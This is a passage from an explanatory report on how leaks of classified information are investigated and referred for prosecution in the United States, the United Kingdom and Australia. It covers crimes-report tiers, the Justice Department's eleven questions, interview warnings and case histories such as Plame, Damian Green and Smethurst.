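The list gives no weights, and the factors can conflict. For example, the most harmful leak may have no leads. Circulation strongly affects the chances of success, since investigators can take a week to interview everyone who had access to a document if there were twelve of them, but not if there were 4,000. The prospect of more disclosures can justify investigating a leak that did little harm by itself. If the same reporter prints a new secret every month, each article may also shorten the list of suspects, because few people will have had access to all the secrets.

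Who decides on further investigation depends partly on whether the first inquiry found the source. If it did, the under secretary decides together with the department's general counsel and the head of the branch that classified the information. If it did not, the head of the branch decides after consulting the under secretary and the general counsel. The head of a branch that failed to find its own leaker therefore has the main say over whether anyone else should look, and may prefer to drop an embarrassing case.

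Under the Department of Defense's directive on serious security incidents, which include media leaks, the under secretary decides whether a case needs more investigation, in consultation with the general counsel and the head of the branch that classified the information. This applies whether or not the first inquiry identified anyone. A directive sets policy that manuals carry out, so in a dispute the under secretary would probably make the final decision.

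## Referring a leak for criminal investigation

A US agency that suspects a leak involved a crime reports it to the Justice Department, which decides whether to open a criminal investigation. The agency cannot order the FBI to investigate. *Unauthorized Disclosures of Classified National Security Information*, better known as Intelligence Community Directive 701, sets out the procedure for the CIA, the National Security Agency and the other US intelligence agencies. The directive comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees those agencies.

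*DNI Updates Policy on Classified Leaks* (Aftergood, 2018) dates the directive to 22 December 2017, when it replaced a 2007 version. It seems not to have been revised since. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still includes it but carries a notice that intelligence policies are under review.

The directive counts confirming or acknowledging classified information as a disclosure. A press officer who tells a reporter that a story containing classified information is accurate has therefore leaked, even if the reporter already had every detail.

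### From the first inquiry to the crimes report

The agency where the information originated makes a preliminary inquiry to establish whether a leak occurred. It consults analysts, public affairs staff, records managers, security officers and lawyers. If the inquiry confirms a leak likely to damage national security, and the agency's head decides the facts warrant it, the agency files a crimes report, which formally notifies the Justice Department of a possible crime.

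According to an explainer from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the duty to file these reports comes from a federal statute, a presidential order and a 1995 agreement. Attorney General Janet Reno, the defence secretary and the heads of several intelligence agencies signed the agreement, *Reporting of Information Concerning Federal Crimes*. It requires a report when there is a "reasonable basis", meaning facts that would lead a person of reasonable caution to believe that someone has committed, is committing or will commit a crime. The duty applies regardless of which authority has jurisdiction, so an agency's lawyers do not have to settle that question before they report.

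When the suspect works for the agency, the agreement limits what its chief lawyer may do to check the allegation. The lawyer may ordinarily examine the agency's files and premises, consult public records, and interview the person who complained and other employees who might confirm or refute the claim. The agreement treats leaking classified information as a serious felony, so the agency should ordinarily not interview the accused. The lawyer may do so in an emergency, for example to stop someone destroying evidence, but must otherwise first consult the agency's inspector general, military criminal investigators or the Justice Department about how to conduct the interview.

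If the agency sees no risk that an investigation or trial would reveal secrets or endanger an operation, the report goes to the FBI, with a copy to the Justice Department. If it does see such a risk, the report goes to the Justice Department first, with a copy to the FBI and an explanation of the risk. Leak cases will usually take the second route, because a trial may require prosecutors to discuss the leaked secret in court.

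The Justice Department's National Security Division has received reports of leaks since 2007. It refers a case to the FBI if it considers an investigation appropriate, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Department of Justice's Issuance of Compulsory Process* (2024). The review covers four investigations of leaks to the press in 2017. In one of them, the leaked information had originated with the FBI, which reported the leak to the division and then investigated it.

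The Pentagon now has a more direct route to prosecutors. On 13 July 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a joint task force with the Justice Department on leaks to the media. He authorised the Pentagon's general counsel to demand information and records from the whole department (Stassis, 2026, *US creates task force to prosecute leaks to news media, Hegseth says*). Staff have two days to respond in full, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Pentagon DOJ Leak Task Force?* TAG24's *Hegseth announces task force to prosecute leaks to the news media* reports that the general counsel can also pass the information straight to the Justice Department. Several intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, belong to the Pentagon, so a leak from one of them could now reach prosecutors through either channel. The task force may speed up the collection of records, but prosecutors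 will still need to know what leaked, who had access to it and whether they could use it in court.

### The three tiers and the eleven questions

The directive sorts crimes reports into three tiers according to what the agency wants to happen next:

- In a Tier 1 report, the agency recommends no further action because an investigation is not warranted or not feasible, usually because too many people had the information.
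- In a Tier 2 report, the agency asks the Justice Department to agree to an internal investigation.
- In a Tier 3 report, the agency asks for a criminal investigation by the FBI.

Even a leak that the agency wants to drop therefore goes to the Justice Department.

The tier also determines how much of the department's standard questionnaire the agency must answer. MuckRock's *The 11 questions the Justice Department wants answered in leak cases* found a 1977 CIA memo that mentions the eleven questions by name. Reno compared answering them to filing a police report, according to FAS. The answers help prosecutors decide whether an investigation is likely to be productive and where to start it.

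| Question | Tiers that must answer it |
|---|---|
| 1. Where and when did the information appear, and who wrote and published it? | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2. Which statements are classified, and was the classification proper? | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 3. Is the published information accurate? | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 4. Did it come from a particular document, and if so, where did that document originate? | 2 and 3 |
| 5. How widely had the information officially circulated? | 2 and 3 |
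| 6. Had the government officially released it before? | 3 |
| 7. Had anyone asked for permission to publish or release it? | 3 |
| 8. Had enough already been published for an outsider to make an educated guess? | 3 |
| 9. Can prosecutors use the information in court, and who could testify about its classification? | 2 and 3 |
| 10. Had the government decided to declassify it before it was published? | 3 |
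| 11. What effect could the disclosure have on national defence? | 3 |

A Tier 1 report must also give at least one compelling reason to stop. A Tier 3 report must state what makes the case serious enough for the FBI, such as the sensitivity of the information or the level of harm.

Most of the questions repeat the checks that an information owner makes when sorting a leak, but others are mainly for the prosecutor. Question 7 concerns past requests for permission to publish, which may identify somebody who wanted the information out. MuckRock points out that an employee who asks for permission and is refused has created evidence against himself. An employee who expects a refusal therefore has some reason not to ask.

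Question 9 gives the agency something close to a veto over prosecution. If the agency refuses to provide a witness or to let prosecutors use the information, they may be unable to prove their case, even with strong evidence against the leaker. The question also appears in Tier 2, where the agency is not asking for a prosecution. This is probably because the Justice Department may still want to prosecute and needs to know whether it could bring the case to trial.

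A weakness of dividing the questions this way is that a Tier 1 report does not have to describe the harm, so an agency could ask the Justice Department to close a very damaging case without telling it how damaging the leak was. Tier 1 and Tier 2 reports also do not have to state whether the government had already released the information. Under the directive, the preliminary inquiry should cover all eleven questions, so the agency should know the answer, but it does not have to report it.

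In a 2003 case, the columnist Robert Novak named Valerie Plame, an undercover CIA officer, in an article on 14 July, and *Newsday* confirmed her undercover status eight days later. The CIA notified the Justice Department on 30 July and answered the eleven questions in a memo dated 8 September. It asked for an FBI investigation on 16 September, about nine weeks after Novak's article.

The CIA answered that the information about Plame was accurate, properly classified and never officially released, and that it had not come from a particular document. It also wrote that her covert work was "widely known throughout the Intelligence Community". That answer might have justified closing the case under the later tier system, but the CIA asked for a criminal investigation, warning that the disclosure could limit her future assignments and affect her past contacts. Wide circulation makes a source harder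 to find, but an agency may still decide that the harm justifies an investigation.

The CIA was more guarded about a trial. It promised to work with the prosecutor but expected the case to limit the exposure of secrets and make full use of the Classified Information Procedures Act, which lets a judge approve an unclassified substitute for secret evidence. A jury later convicted Lewis Libby, the vice president's chief of staff, of lying to investigators and obstructing the case, but prosecutors charged nobody with the leak itself.

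### Waiting up to 21 days

An agency that files a Tier 2 report may not start the parts of its internal investigation that could affect a criminal case until the Justice Department agrees or 21 days have passed since the agency notified the department, whichever comes first. The 21 days are presumably calendar days, since the directive counts some of its other deadlines in business days.

The intelligence agencies' 21-day deadline keeps the Justice Department from holding up an internal investigation by not replying. The Pentagon's stop rule has no such deadline and so risks long delays. However, a busy prosecutor may not assess the case within the 21 days.

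Read literally, the directive ends the waiting period when the Justice Department either agrees or asks for more information. An agency could then confront its suspect while prosecutors were still deciding whether to take the case. The flow chart attached to the directive suggests a more sensible reading, in which the agency responds to a request by supplying the information or helping the FBI investigate.

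While it waits, the agency should avoid five steps:

- interviewing the suspect voluntarily
- interviewing the suspect under compulsion
- giving the suspect a polygraph test
- seizing evidence from the suspect, such as a desktop computer or papers
- asking outside companies, such as phone or internet providers, for an employee's records

From the moment it discovers the leak, the agency may still study server and print logs, internal phone records, building entry and exit records, and personnel files. It may also interview subject experts. Most of this work uses records the agency already holds, and the suspect need not learn about it. The five forbidden steps would alert the suspect or risk doing so, since a phone company employee, for example, might mention the request. Interviewing experts could also alert the suspect, because the people who know most about a secret report are often among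 its readers, and one of them may be the source.

The permitted records can matter a lot in court. The Justice Department's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026) announced that the FBI had arrested a contractor in October 2026 on suspicion of passing defence information to someone who posted classified material online. The Standard's *US accuses government contractor of leaking classified info to girlfriend's Substack* (2026) reports that an FBI agent's affidavit cites database access logs and badge swipes as well as phone records and emails. The charge is still an allegation.

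### Voluntary and compelled interviews

Each of the two kinds of interview on the list has its own written warning for public employees. Both warnings concern the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people from having to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case.

The Garrity warning takes its name from *Garrity v. New Jersey*, a 1967 Supreme Court decision. State investigators had questioned police officers about a scheme to fix traffic tickets and told them they would lose their jobs if they refused to answer. The officers answered, and prosecutors used the answers to convict them. The court held that the threat had compelled the statements in violation of the Fifth Amendment (*Internal Investigations of Government Employees*, a guide by the law firm Burnham & Gorokhov).

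Investigators can keep a statement voluntary by letting the employee refuse to answer without losing the job, according to FLETC, the federal government's law enforcement training organisation. Investigators who use the Garrity warning published by the U.S. Coast Guard tell employees that the interview is voluntary, that they will not be disciplined solely for refusing to answer, and that anything they say may become evidence in a criminal case, a disciplinary case or both.

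Unlike a Garrity warning, a Kalkines warning requires the employee to answer or risk dismissal, but prosecutors may not use the answers in a criminal case against the employee (The Foreign Service Journal, 2005). Investigators give this warning, named after a 1973 case in the US Court of Claims, when the government has already chosen not to prosecute. The journal's advice to diplomats adds that a Garrity warning does not necessarily mean that anyone wants to prosecute.

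An agency that wants to know how a leak happened will often prefer a Kalkines interview, but the Justice Department decides whether to forgo prosecution. If the agency compels a confession too early, prosecutors may be unable to use it and may also have to show that their other evidence did not come from it. The 1995 agreement therefore bars agencies from immunising what an accused employee says in an interview during the preliminary inquiry.

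A Garrity interview doesn't cause that problem, but the directive also prohibits one during the waiting period. The directive doesn't explain why, but any interview would alert the suspect before the FBI had looked at the case.

After 21 days without a reply, the agency may investigate, but prosecutors have not ruled out prosecution. The *Reporting of Information Concerning Federal Crimes* agreement still requires the agency to coordinate its investigation with them to avoid harming a criminal case. The agency would therefore be prudent to use the Garrity warning at first and switch to the Kalkines warning only after the Justice Department expressly declines to prosecute.

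### What happens after a declination

The National Security Division can decline a Tier 3 case at the start or ask the FBI to investigate. If it declines, it sends the agency a letter explaining why, and the agency may investigate internally or close the case. If the FBI investigates, it reports to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute. If the department decides not to prosecute, the agency has another chance to investigate internally or take administrative action.

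A criminal investigation can obtain evidence that an agency cannot. In two of the four investigations that the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General reviewed, prosecutors obtained phone and email records linked to two members of Congress and 43 congressional staff, all of whom had or might have received the classified information through their work. The records showed who had contacted whom, but not what they said. Prosecutors turned to reporters' records only about three years later, because department policy required them to try other reasonable means first.

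Evidence of contact with a reporter can mislead investigators. In one case, records showed that a senior committee staffer had been in touch with the reporters at the relevant time. Prosecutors obtained warrants for further records, including the content of the staffer's emails, and the FBI interviewed the staffer. Investigators then concluded that the staffer was probably not the source. The department closed all four investigations without charging anyone with the disclosures.

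A prosecutor's decision to drop the case does not clear the employee. The agency needs less proof than a court does, and the prosecutor may have stopped only because a trial was too likely to reveal secrets. If the agency suspends or withdraws an employee's access to classified information, it must record this in Scattered Castles, the intelligence agencies' shared security database, which makes it harder for the employee to regain access at another agency.

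An agency may prefer to drop an embarrassing case once the FBI is no longer involved, so the directive also involves the intelligence community's inspector general, whose remit covers all the agencies. When the FBI does not investigate a case, or the Justice Department declines to prosecute, the intelligence community's inspector general reviews it with the agency's own. Together they decide whether an inspector general should conduct an administrative investigation. If only one agency is involved, its own inspector general will generally conduct it.

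Agencies must also send the watchdog their reports on cases they investigated themselves. The stated aim is to prevent agencies from closing cases prematurely when administrative action is possible. If an internal investigation uncovers new evidence of a crime, the Justice Department must be notified, so a case can return to prosecutors after they have declined it.

This protection seems weakest in Tier 1. The watchdog receives a copy of every crimes report, but its task under the directive is to look for possible administrative investigations among Tier 2 and Tier 3 cases. An agency that wanted to avoid scrutiny would therefore have a better chance if it called a leak untraceable at the outset than if it requested an FBI investigation and hoped for a refusal.

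The watchdog's independence is also limited because the director of national intelligence can stop it from investigating after determining that this is necessary to protect vital national security interests. The director must then notify the congressional intelligence committees, as Aftergood notes. A director who used the power to hide an embarrassing leak would therefore have to explain the decision to people outside the executive branch.

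### When a foreign power may have the information

A different duty applies if classified information may have reached a foreign power or someone acting for one. The head of the agency must then ensure that the FBI is told immediately. The statute is now section 3381 of title 50 of the US Code, and OpenJurist's *50 USC 402a* reproduces it under its former number.

The agency must notify the FBI of any information, whatever its origin, indicating that an unauthorised disclosure to a foreign power is happening or may have happened. It does not have to confirm the leak, assess the damage or answer the eleven questions first, and the 21-day rule does not delay the notice. If a print log suggests that an employee copied a secret report the night before meeting a foreign diplomat, the agency should call the FBI that day, even though the meeting may turn out to be innocent.

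The duty to alert the FBI at once seems to apply only when something points to a foreign recipient beyond the general public. Read literally, it could cover every secret that appears in print, because foreign intelligence services also read newspapers. The tier system would then make little sense, since agencies would have to alert the FBI at once to leaks that they could then recommend closing. Where it is unclear whether there was such a recipient, the agency should alert the FBI.

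### One leak in three versions

Suppose that on Monday 1 June 2026, a newspaper reports that a foreign navy has moved missile batteries to a stretch of coast. The article quotes a Secret assessment by an American intelligence agency, based on satellite photographs. The quoted passage is accurate, properly classified and unreleased. Its disclosure is likely to cause damage because the navy can now hide the batteries. In each version below, the agency finishes its preliminary inquiry in two weeks and files a crimes report on Monday 15 June.

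In the first version, 4,000 people across the government had opened the assessment. The agency files a Tier 1 report in which it identifies the article, marks the classified passage, confirms that the passage is accurate, and explains that it is stopping there because the assessment circulated widely. It also shortens the distribution list for later assessments.

The decision is easy to defend if the agency can only interview 4,000 people. It is harder to defend if the agency can search electronic records, since a computer can compare 4,000 names with a list of calls to the newspaper about as easily as 60. The directive allows that search as soon as the leak comes to light. The agency would do well to search its own records before it calls the case untraceable, although many of the 4,000 may work elsewhere, where it cannot check their phones.

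In the second version, only 60 people have opened the assessment. The agency files a Tier 2 report, which adds the document's details, the list of readers and the name of an expert who could testify. It asks the Justice Department to agree to an internal investigation. The waiting period runs until Monday 6 July unless the department replies sooner.

During those three weeks, the agency finds that 11 of the readers printed the assessment. One of them, an analyst, called the newspaper from his desk two days before the article appeared, and entry records show he was in the building at the time. Nobody asks him about the call or touches his computer. He may have called for an unrelated reason, such as renewing a subscription. The agency's lawyers must also consider whether he may be a legally protected whistleblower.

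The Justice Department has not replied by the end of 6 July. The agency tells the National Security Division that it is starting its investigation. It invites the analyst to an interview with a Garrity warning, because nobody has ruled out a prosecution. He declines to answer, and the agency cannot discipline him for that alone. The agency then asks the division whether it will prosecute. In August, the division declines, which allows the agency to interview him again, this time with a Kalkines warning that he must answer or risk his job. He admits giving the assessment to a reporter and loses his access, and the agency sends its case report to the inspector general of the intelligence community.

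In the third version, there are again 60 readers, but the passage came from an officer in the foreign navy, not from satellite photographs. The article repeats a phrase that could identify him. The agency warns him the day the article appears, without waiting for the preliminary inquiry. It then files a Tier 3 report, with answers to all eleven questions, and cites the danger to its source as the reason for a criminal investigation.

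The National Security Division asks the FBI to open a case. The agency hands over the print, phone and entry records and leaves the analyst alone. The FBI gets records from his mobile phone company, which show dozens of messages to the same reporter. It then gets a warrant to search the phone and finds a photograph of the assessment.

The prosecutors now have to return to question 9, because a witness explaining why the passage was secret might have to confirm that the agency had a source in the foreign navy. They look for an unclassified substitute, but the agency concludes that even a vague account would help the navy identify the officer, whose family still lives there. The Justice Department declines to prosecute. The agency interviews the analyst with a Kalkines warning and withdraws his access, the same penalty he received when the secret came from satellite photographs.

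## Leaks that involve several agencies or countries

An American intelligence report on a foreign air defence system may draw on one agency's intercepted phone calls, another agency's satellite photographs and a tip from an ally's spy. If the report leaks, each contributor has had secrets exposed and has a reason to investigate. Separate investigations would interview the same authorised readers several times, giving them practice at answering the questions. One body therefore needs to lead the investigation, and the other contributors need to find out quickly which of their secrets were exposed.

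### Choosing a lead investigator in the United States

Inside the Pentagon, the under secretary for intelligence and security decides who investigates when responsibility for a case is unclear or shared. The Department of Defense's directive on serious security incidents requires branches to refer such cases to the under secretary, who consults the heads of those branches before assigning them.

The directive contains no criteria for the choice. If an Army document leaks from a Navy computer, the Army knows best what the document reveals, but the Navy holds the computer's records and can order its sailors to answer questions. It would make sense for the Navy to search for the source and the Army to assess the damage.

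The under secretary does not need to handle simpler mistakes. The Department of Defense's information security manual (2022) requires an official who receives a report about an incident outside their responsibility to make sure it reaches the right authority. That authority must then make sure someone conducts an inquiry.

The under secretary cannot assign a case to the CIA, which is outside the Pentagon. For leaks that cross that boundary, the intelligence agencies rely on notifying each other. Under ODNI's directive, an agency that opens a preliminary inquiry into a leak of several agencies' secrets has seven business days to notify the other agencies affected. It must also notify its own inspector general and the inspector general of the intelligence community. The notice identifies the source of the possible leak, such as a newspaper article, and gives the case number if there is one.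 If the agency later finds that the leak also contained another agency's secrets, it has seven business days from that discovery to notify that agency.

The deadline of seven business days is a maximum. An agency that recognises another agency's secret in the press would do well to phone that agency at once, because an informant may be in danger.

The notice does not determine which agency leads, and the directive has no rule for choosing one to run the preliminary inquiry when several are affected. The agencies therefore have to agree on a leader or each examine its own part of the leak. One agency might also recommend closing the case while another asks for the FBI to investigate. The Justice Department would then receive both reports and could decide between them, but the agencies would already have duplicated some of the work.

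### Material that goes astray between two offices

Under Pentagon rules, the sending office investigates material mishandled in transit if the receiving office finds that a compromise occurred. The receiving office must treat the material as compromised if it passed through a foreign postal system, if damage to the container exposed the contents, or if someone sent it over a circuit not approved for classified information. The receiving office passes on what it has learned about the incident. Even if it rules out a compromise, it tells the sender about the faulty packing or transmission.

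The rule that the sender investigates suits most packing mistakes, because the sender knows who packed the material and whose secrets it contained. It works less well if somebody tore the envelope open on the way, because the sender has to investigate something that happened after the envelope left the building, and the best evidence, the envelope itself, is in another office. The receiving office's duty to share information matters most in these cases.

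When material passes between governments, a signed receipt helps establish who was responsible for it. The receipt documents the transfer of security jurisdiction and alerts the recipient government that it must now protect the material. If a file disappears from a foreign ministry after an official there signed for it, the ministry's government would normally have to investigate. The Pentagon may not always have a receipt, because most foreign governments waive the requirement for their lowest grade of protected information, usually called "Restricted".

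If classified American information goes missing while a foreign government holds it, the report goes to the Pentagon branch where the information originated, the original classification authority and two central security offices. Those offices can assess the damage and ask the foreign government for its findings, but they have no power to question its employees.

### When two inspectors general have a claim

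The inspector general of the intelligence community and an agency's own inspector general may both have authority to investigate the same leak. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence requires them to decide quickly who will investigate, to avoid duplicating work. If they cannot agree, they may ask for help from the Intelligence Community Inspectors General Forum, where the agencies' inspectors general coordinate their work. If the forum does not resolve the dispute, the matter goes to the director of national intelligence and the head of the affected department.

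The last step is awkward because it lets the heads of the organisations under scrutiny choose their investigator. A department head who feared an embarrassing finding might favour the inspector general who seemed less likely to make one. The directive also has no procedure for settling a disagreement between the director and the department head. Both problems are good reasons for the inspectors general to reach an agreement in the forum.

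### Telling an ally that its secrets are out

Under section 2001.48 of title 32 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR text), a US agency where a compromise occurred must tell any foreign government whose information or interests the compromise affected about the circumstances and findings that concern that government. It must give the same notice to any other US agency whose information was involved.

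A US military unit that loses an ally's document reports the loss through its own branch rather than directly to the ally. The branch's senior security official tells the Pentagon's under secretary for policy. An office for international security programmes then notifies the foreign government, or NATO if the document belongs to the alliance, and coordinates with it. Using one channel prevents the ally from receiving different accounts from different commands. But the report has to pass through several offices before it reaches the ally, and the Department of Defense requires it to move "promptly" without setting a number of days.

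The notice to a foreign government normally leaves out any weakness in the American security system that contributed to the compromise. The regulation gives no reason for this, but the most likely one is that the same weakness may still exist elsewhere. If a spy copied an ally's report by exploiting a flaw in a widely used American network, a description of the flaw would help anyone who wanted to copy other reports from the network, including those of other allies. The description might leak from the ally's files, or the ally might use it, since even friendly governments sometimes spy on each other.

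This caution can leave the ally unable to judge whether the next document it sends will be any safer, even though it learns which of its secrets have leaked. The word "normally" allows exceptions, and the case for one is strong when the ally uses the same equipment and has the same flaw. In other cases, the agency could at least tell the ally whether it has fixed the problem.

The ally's ownership of the information also limits whom investigators may consult. American officials need the originating government's consent before releasing its information to anyone in a third country, if an agreement with that government requires it. A US agency that traced a leaked British document to Canada might therefore have to ask the British government before showing the document to the Canadian police.

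### The United Kingdom

British departments usually investigate their own leaks. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of the government, takes on serious cases and those that involve several departments. If it suspects a crime, it can ask the police to investigate. The Metropolitan Police's Counter Terrorism Command is responsible nationally for alleged breaches of the Official Secrets Acts.

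The 2008 arrest of Damian Green, the opposition Conservative Party's immigration spokesman, showed how much a leak investigation depends on what the Cabinet Office tells the police. Christopher Galley, a junior official at the Home Office, the interior ministry, had been passing Green documents, including a list of Labour members of parliament who might rebel over a counterterrorism bill. After internal inquiries failed to find the source, the Cabinet Office wrote to the Metropolitan Police on 8 October to ask for help, saying that leaks had already done considerable damage to national security.

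Police arrested Galley on 19 November and Green on 27 November, on suspicion of offences connected with misconduct in public office. They searched Green's homes and offices, including the one in parliament, for which they had no warrant. In April 2009, Keir Starmer, then the chief prosecutor for England and Wales, decided not to charge either man. He found that the leaked information was not secret and did not affect national security. The Home Office dismissed Galley the same month.

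The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee concluded that frustrated officials may have given the police an exaggerated impression of the damage. The Cabinet Office may have had other, more serious leaks in mind when it wrote its letter, but nobody had linked those to Galley. Two police reviews followed in October 2009. Ian Johnston, a former chief constable, called the manner of Green's arrest disproportionate. Denis O'Connor, the chief inspector of constabulary, thought the police should take leak cases only when they involved breaches of official secrecy or other serious crime. The Cabinet Office, police and prosecutors also drew up a protocol for consulting one another early. If a prosecutor had read the Home Office documents in October 2008, the police might never have gone to parliament.

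In 2019, the Cabinet Office kept the investigation of a much more sensitive leak. On 24 April, the *Daily Telegraph* reported that the National Security Council, a committee of senior ministers and intelligence chiefs, had agreed at a meeting the day before to let the Chinese company Huawei supply parts of Britain's 5G phone network. The cabinet secretary, Mark Sedwill, opened an inquiry and asked those who had attended to cooperate. On 1 May, Prime Minister Theresa May dismissed the defence secretary, Gavin Williamson, citing "compelling evidence" that he was responsible, which he denied.

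Opposition politicians called for a criminal investigation, but the government considered the matter closed. On 4 May, Neil Basu, the head of counterterrorism policing, said he had spoken to the Cabinet Office about the leaked material and was satisfied that disclosing it did not breach the Official Secrets Act. He also saw no basis for investigating misconduct in public office.

A prime minister can dismiss ministers at will, so May did not need proof that would satisfy a court. The quick inquiry helped her, because the intelligence chiefs might have stopped speaking freely in the council if the source had stayed on it for months. However, Williamson lost his post without a hearing in which he could test the evidence. Sedwill was also the national security adviser, with a direct interest in the council's confidentiality, and the police relied on his office's account of what had leaked. An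 outside investigator would have taken longer but would have been harder to accuse of bias.

Basu took a different view of a leak that July, when the *Mail on Sunday* published cables in which the ambassador to Washington, Kim Darroch, criticised President Trump's administration. Darroch resigned, and the police opened a criminal investigation. Basu said the leak had damaged Britain's international relations and that there was a clear public interest in finding those responsible.

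Prosecutors must prove damage for most offences under the Official Secrets Act 1989, which still covers leaks by officials. They need not prove it against current or former members of the intelligence services, who commit an offence by disclosing intelligence information without authority. If a British official discloses confidential information from another state, its confidentiality alone may be enough to establish that the disclosure was damaging. Most prosecutions under the Act also need the consent of the attorney general, who is a member of the government, so the government could have to decide whether to prosecute one of its own ministers.

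### Australia

Australian departments refer leaks directly to the Australian Federal Police (AFP), rather than through a body like the Cabinet Office. The AFP's *Investigative services for government bodies* tells them to report a suspected crime within the force's jurisdiction before starting an internal investigation. This avoids the problem of an employer questioning a suspect before calling the police. In an emergency, a department can report by phone but must submit a written form within 24 hours.

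The department uses the form to set out the evidence, a harm statement, the actions it could take and the help it can offer investigators. The police can lead the investigation alone or jointly with the department. They agree to consult the department before asking prosecutors whether there has been an offence, and the department must consult the police before commenting publicly on the case.

The harm statement dates from a dispute over press freedom. In April 2018, the head of the Department of Defence complained to the police about a newspaper article containing national security information. In June 2019, officers searched the home of Annika Smethurst, the journalist who wrote the article. The High Court ruled on 15 April 2020 that the warrant was invalid, but declined to order the police to return or destroy the material they had seized. The police then closed the case (Australian Federal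 Police, *AFP statement on the finalisation of the News Corp investigation*).

Peter Dutton, the home affairs minister, introduced the harm statement two months after the search, in a direction to the police commissioner on 9 August 2019. The Minister for Home Affairs' *Ministerial Direction on Investigative Action Involving Journalists* (2019) requires a department that refers a leak to indicate how far it expects the disclosure to "significantly compromise Australia's national security". The minister also expected the police to exhaust other lines of inquiry before involving a journalist or news organisation. The direction does not restrict police investigation of the official who leaked.

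Dutton's wording requires the department to describe the harm but sets no minimum level of harm for a referral. The description gives the police something to weigh before they commit detectives, and a named department has to take responsibility for it. The British case of 2008 suggests that such a description is of limited help, because the Cabinet Office's written claim of damage misled the police. A harm statement is more useful if it deals separately with each leaked document, so that one grave leak cannot make five trivial ones seem more serious.

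The police rank referrals under an operational priority model and may turn a case down. In 2019, they declined to investigate fully a leak of classified advice on a law that would speed up medical transfers of asylum seekers. The head of an intelligence agency had called the leak seriously damaging, but the police said the large number of possible sources left little prospect of identifying a suspect. The Canberra Times' *Classified medevac advice was sent to just a handful of senior officials* later cast doubt on that explanation, using documents released under freedom of information law. The advice may have reached people beyond its original recipients, but a short distribution list would ordinarily be a reason to investigate. The opposition had accused the government of arranging the leak, which made a refusal on weak grounds look worse.

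Refusals to investigate may now get more scrutiny. The Australian Federal Police's *Review into the AFP’s Response to and Management of Sensitive Investigations Released* describes an outside review, delivered on 17 January 2020, that proposed a system for passing difficult cases up to senior officers. The commissioner accepted all 24 of its options in principle. Under the *AFP National Guideline on sensitive investigations* (2023), a case is sensitive if it is likely to interest the public and involves, for example, a journalist, a politician or the running of the government. Officers must brief an assistant commissioner on a sensitive case, or the chief police officer if it belongs to the capital's local force. They may also need a superior's endorsement to reject it.

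The most sensitive cases can go to an oversight board under the deputy commissioner for investigations. Possible triggers include a "serious" leak and a planned search. The guideline doesn't define "serious" but suggests that the harm statement may help officers judge it. Planned searches are included partly so that the board can see whether police are about to act against two media organisations at around the same time. In June 2019, police searched Smethurst's home and the Sydney offices of the Australian Broadcasting Corporation on consecutive days.

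Prosecutors can also stop a case that the police want to pursue. In Australia, charging a journalist has required the attorney general's approval as well since September 2019, according to the International Federation of Journalists' statement *Australia police refer ABC journalist Dan Oakes to Commonwealth prosecutor*. This requirement protects reporters from an overzealous prosecutor, but the attorney general is a politician and may belong to the government whose information was leaked.

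### The three systems compared

| | United States | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on referral? | The head of the intelligence agency where the information originated; for other Pentagon leaks, the under secretary for intelligence and security | The Cabinet Office in serious cases | The department or agency that suffered the leak |
| What harm must they show? | For an intelligence agency's crimes report, likely damage to national security | No fixed test for a referral; for most charges under the 1989 Act, actual or likely damage | A statement of how far the leak is likely to compromise national security |
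| Who can refuse? | The Justice Department | The police, then prosecutors or the attorney general | The Federal Police, then prosecutors; the attorney general if the accused is a journalist |
| What happens after a refusal? | The agency may investigate internally, and inspectors general review the intelligence agencies' cases | The employer may discipline an official, and the prime minister may dismiss a minister | The department may use its own disciplinary powers |

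## What handoffs gain and what they cost

Under the American, British and Australian systems, some leak cases should leave the office where they began. Moving a case takes time, and the people who receive it usually know less about the leaked material than the people who hand it over. A handoff therefore makes sense only if the receiving unit can do something important that the first unit cannot.

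### What another unit can add

The most obvious gain is legal power, since criminal investigators can get a warrant for a private phone and a security officer cannot. Investigators also know how to collect evidence that will survive a challenge in court, which matters far more when a prosecutor wants a conviction than when the worst penalty is a reprimand.

An outside investigator may also be freer to follow evidence towards senior officials, although there are few examples. The Intercept's *CIA Drove Spike in Media Leak Investigation Requests Under Trump* lists the cases against David Petraeus and James Cartwright, a retired Marine general, among the very few leak investigations of top officials that led to criminal charges. Cartwright pleaded guilty in October 2016 to lying to federal agents who were investigating disclosures to two journalists. President Obama pardoned him before sentencing.

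Referral also lets agencies save scarce investigators for the worst leaks. In June 2000, Attorney General Janet Reno told a Senate committee that the Justice Department received roughly 50 crimes reports a year about leaks to the media. Because the department and the FBI had limited resources, agencies asked for a criminal investigation of only the most damaging leaks, usually 20 to 25 a year. The department opened investigations into almost all of those, according to FAS.

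### What gets lost on the way

Delay is the most familiar drawback, and some of it occurs before the handoff. In 2017, the CIA referred many leaks from the year before and a few from 2014 and 2015. By then, witnesses would have forgotten details and some evidence would have been harder to get. Even a prompt referral does not guarantee a quick result. In the Cartwright case, the National Security Agency sent the Justice Department three reports two weeks after one of the articles appeared, but Cartwright did not plead guilty until more than four years later.

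The receiving unit may also lack information that the first unit could easily have supplied. In 2010, the Justice Department told Congress that most leak referrals did not contain enough information to start an investigation. The most common omission was a full list of people with authorised access to the leaked information, the Federation of American Scientists reported. An agency can often compile that list from its own records, and without it FBI agents have no list of suspects.

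Handoffs also duplicate work, as when FBI agents repeat an inquiry officer's informal interviews. This may be unavoidable, since an inquiry officer who conducted every interview to a detective's standard would not finish in ten days.

A case can also end up with nobody working on it, for example if an agency assumes that the FBI is investigating while the FBI waits for the agency's list of readers. The risk is greater when the source seems to work somewhere else. A former CIA official told The Intercept that his colleagues broadly agreed that leaks in 2017 were coming largely from the House Intelligence Committee, which received CIA reports. The CIA could refer those leaks but could not discipline the committee's staff. When the Justice Department declines a case, it explains why in a letter, which helps because the agency then knows that the case has come back.

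A criminal investigation can also damage the career of an employee who is never charged, and leave them with a large legal bill. This is a reason to be careful about referring weak cases, even when the Justice Department can easily turn them down.

### The American record

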